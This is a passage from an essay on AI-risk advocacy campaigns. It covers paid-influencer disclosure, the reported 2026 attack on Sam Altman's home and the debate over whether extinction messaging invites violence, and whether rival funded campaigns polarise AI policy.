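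Paid influencers often say they only promote what they already believe. Josh Greene, who has taken money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them, says this. He may well be sincere, but his viewers can't tell a sincere endorsement from a purchased one unless he mentions the money. Leicht's warning about astroturfing gives AI risk groups a further reason to be open about payments.

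Creator Congress, a group for influencers interested in politics, has a code of conduct that asks creators to say when they have been paid, whether or not the law requires it. Both sides could adopt this standard. For AI campaigns, creators should disclose the payment in the video itself, name the funder, and say whether the funder approved the script. They should refuse any contract that forbids this. Kendall Boyle, a TikToker in Michigan, received one such offer in an email saying that the "paid partnership label will not be included".

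### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

The suspect had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer reports that he had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. A Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

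Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and other industry figures blamed the attack on inflammatory language from "doomers". OpenAI had been the target, but it also has a commercial interest in discrediting people who want to restrict it. Transformer's article suggests that an attack may have been foreseeable once the field had raised the alarm without building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into politics. But it points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

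The climate comparison is helpful but imperfect. Some warnings about AI give a deadline of only a few years and concern a handful of companies with famous leaders, which could make violence seem more urgent to someone already considering it.

If the reports are accurate, the suspect knew the arguments about extinction and took them seriously. Nobody has shown that those arguments caused the attack, or that he would have been peaceful without them. His state of mind, his personal life or general anger at rich executives could also have mattered. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. Many of the Reddit and Instagram users who celebrated the attack came from outside the AI safety field and resembled those who made a folk hero of the man accused of killing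 a health insurance executive in 2024.

The case provides even less evidence about outreach to a low-engagement audience. The suspect's known contacts with the subject were a book, a discussion server and his own essays. A short video may have introduced him to it, but none has been reported. A single attack also can't show how much a campaign raises the risk of violence. Surveys wouldn't help, because if a video reached ten million people and made one of them dangerous, no survey would detect that effect.

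People who think the danger is real can reasonably answer that the chance of one listener responding with a crime is no reason to keep quiet. They can still choose words that don't seem to invite one. John Sherman lost his job at the Center for AI Safety after clips emerged of a podcast in which he described burning down AI companies' labs as the "proper reaction" to their race. The centre said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives. There is no public evidence that his remark influenced the attack on Altman.

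Sherman's explanation might satisfy someone who heard the whole episode, but most people saw a clip. Before releasing a recording, a campaign should look for any sentence that would sound like encouragement if it were posted alone. It can check a potential spokesperson's old episodes in the same way before hiring that person. A frightening video should also suggest something lawful that viewers can do, and groups with a public chat server need moderators who know when to contact the police.

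### Whether rival campaigns polarise policy

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the money going to both camps has polarised the field. She told The Washington Post that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. She thinks this undermines policy just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Experiments have mostly failed to support a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts individual readers from other harms. But even if the public cared about every kind of harm, a fight between two well-funded camps could still lead governments to neglect civil rights.

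Some of the industry's allies treat the subject as a fight between camps. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative views. The articles calling AI companies "woke" also present the issue as part of an existing political divide.

The divide does not yet closely follow party lines. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute points out that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the left have all endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities. Both conservatives and liberals in Engagious's focus groups supported specific safety rules. Even when voters agree, politicians can still become polarised, particularly if they depend on donors who have taken sides.

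Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. A campaign that avoided every conflict to prevent polarisation could end up asking for very little.

No published study seems to have measured how much the campaigns contribute to polarisation. The Trump administration might have opposed AI regulation without them, and donors may be responding to a split that already existed. Pollsters could ask the same question about a specific rule, such as compulsory safety tests, every few months and report the answers by party. If the gap between the parties grew faster in states with heavy advertising than in similar states without it, Hickok's explanation would be more convincing. A campaign could use the same figures to decide whether to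 change its messengers before support for the rule came to depend on party loyalty.
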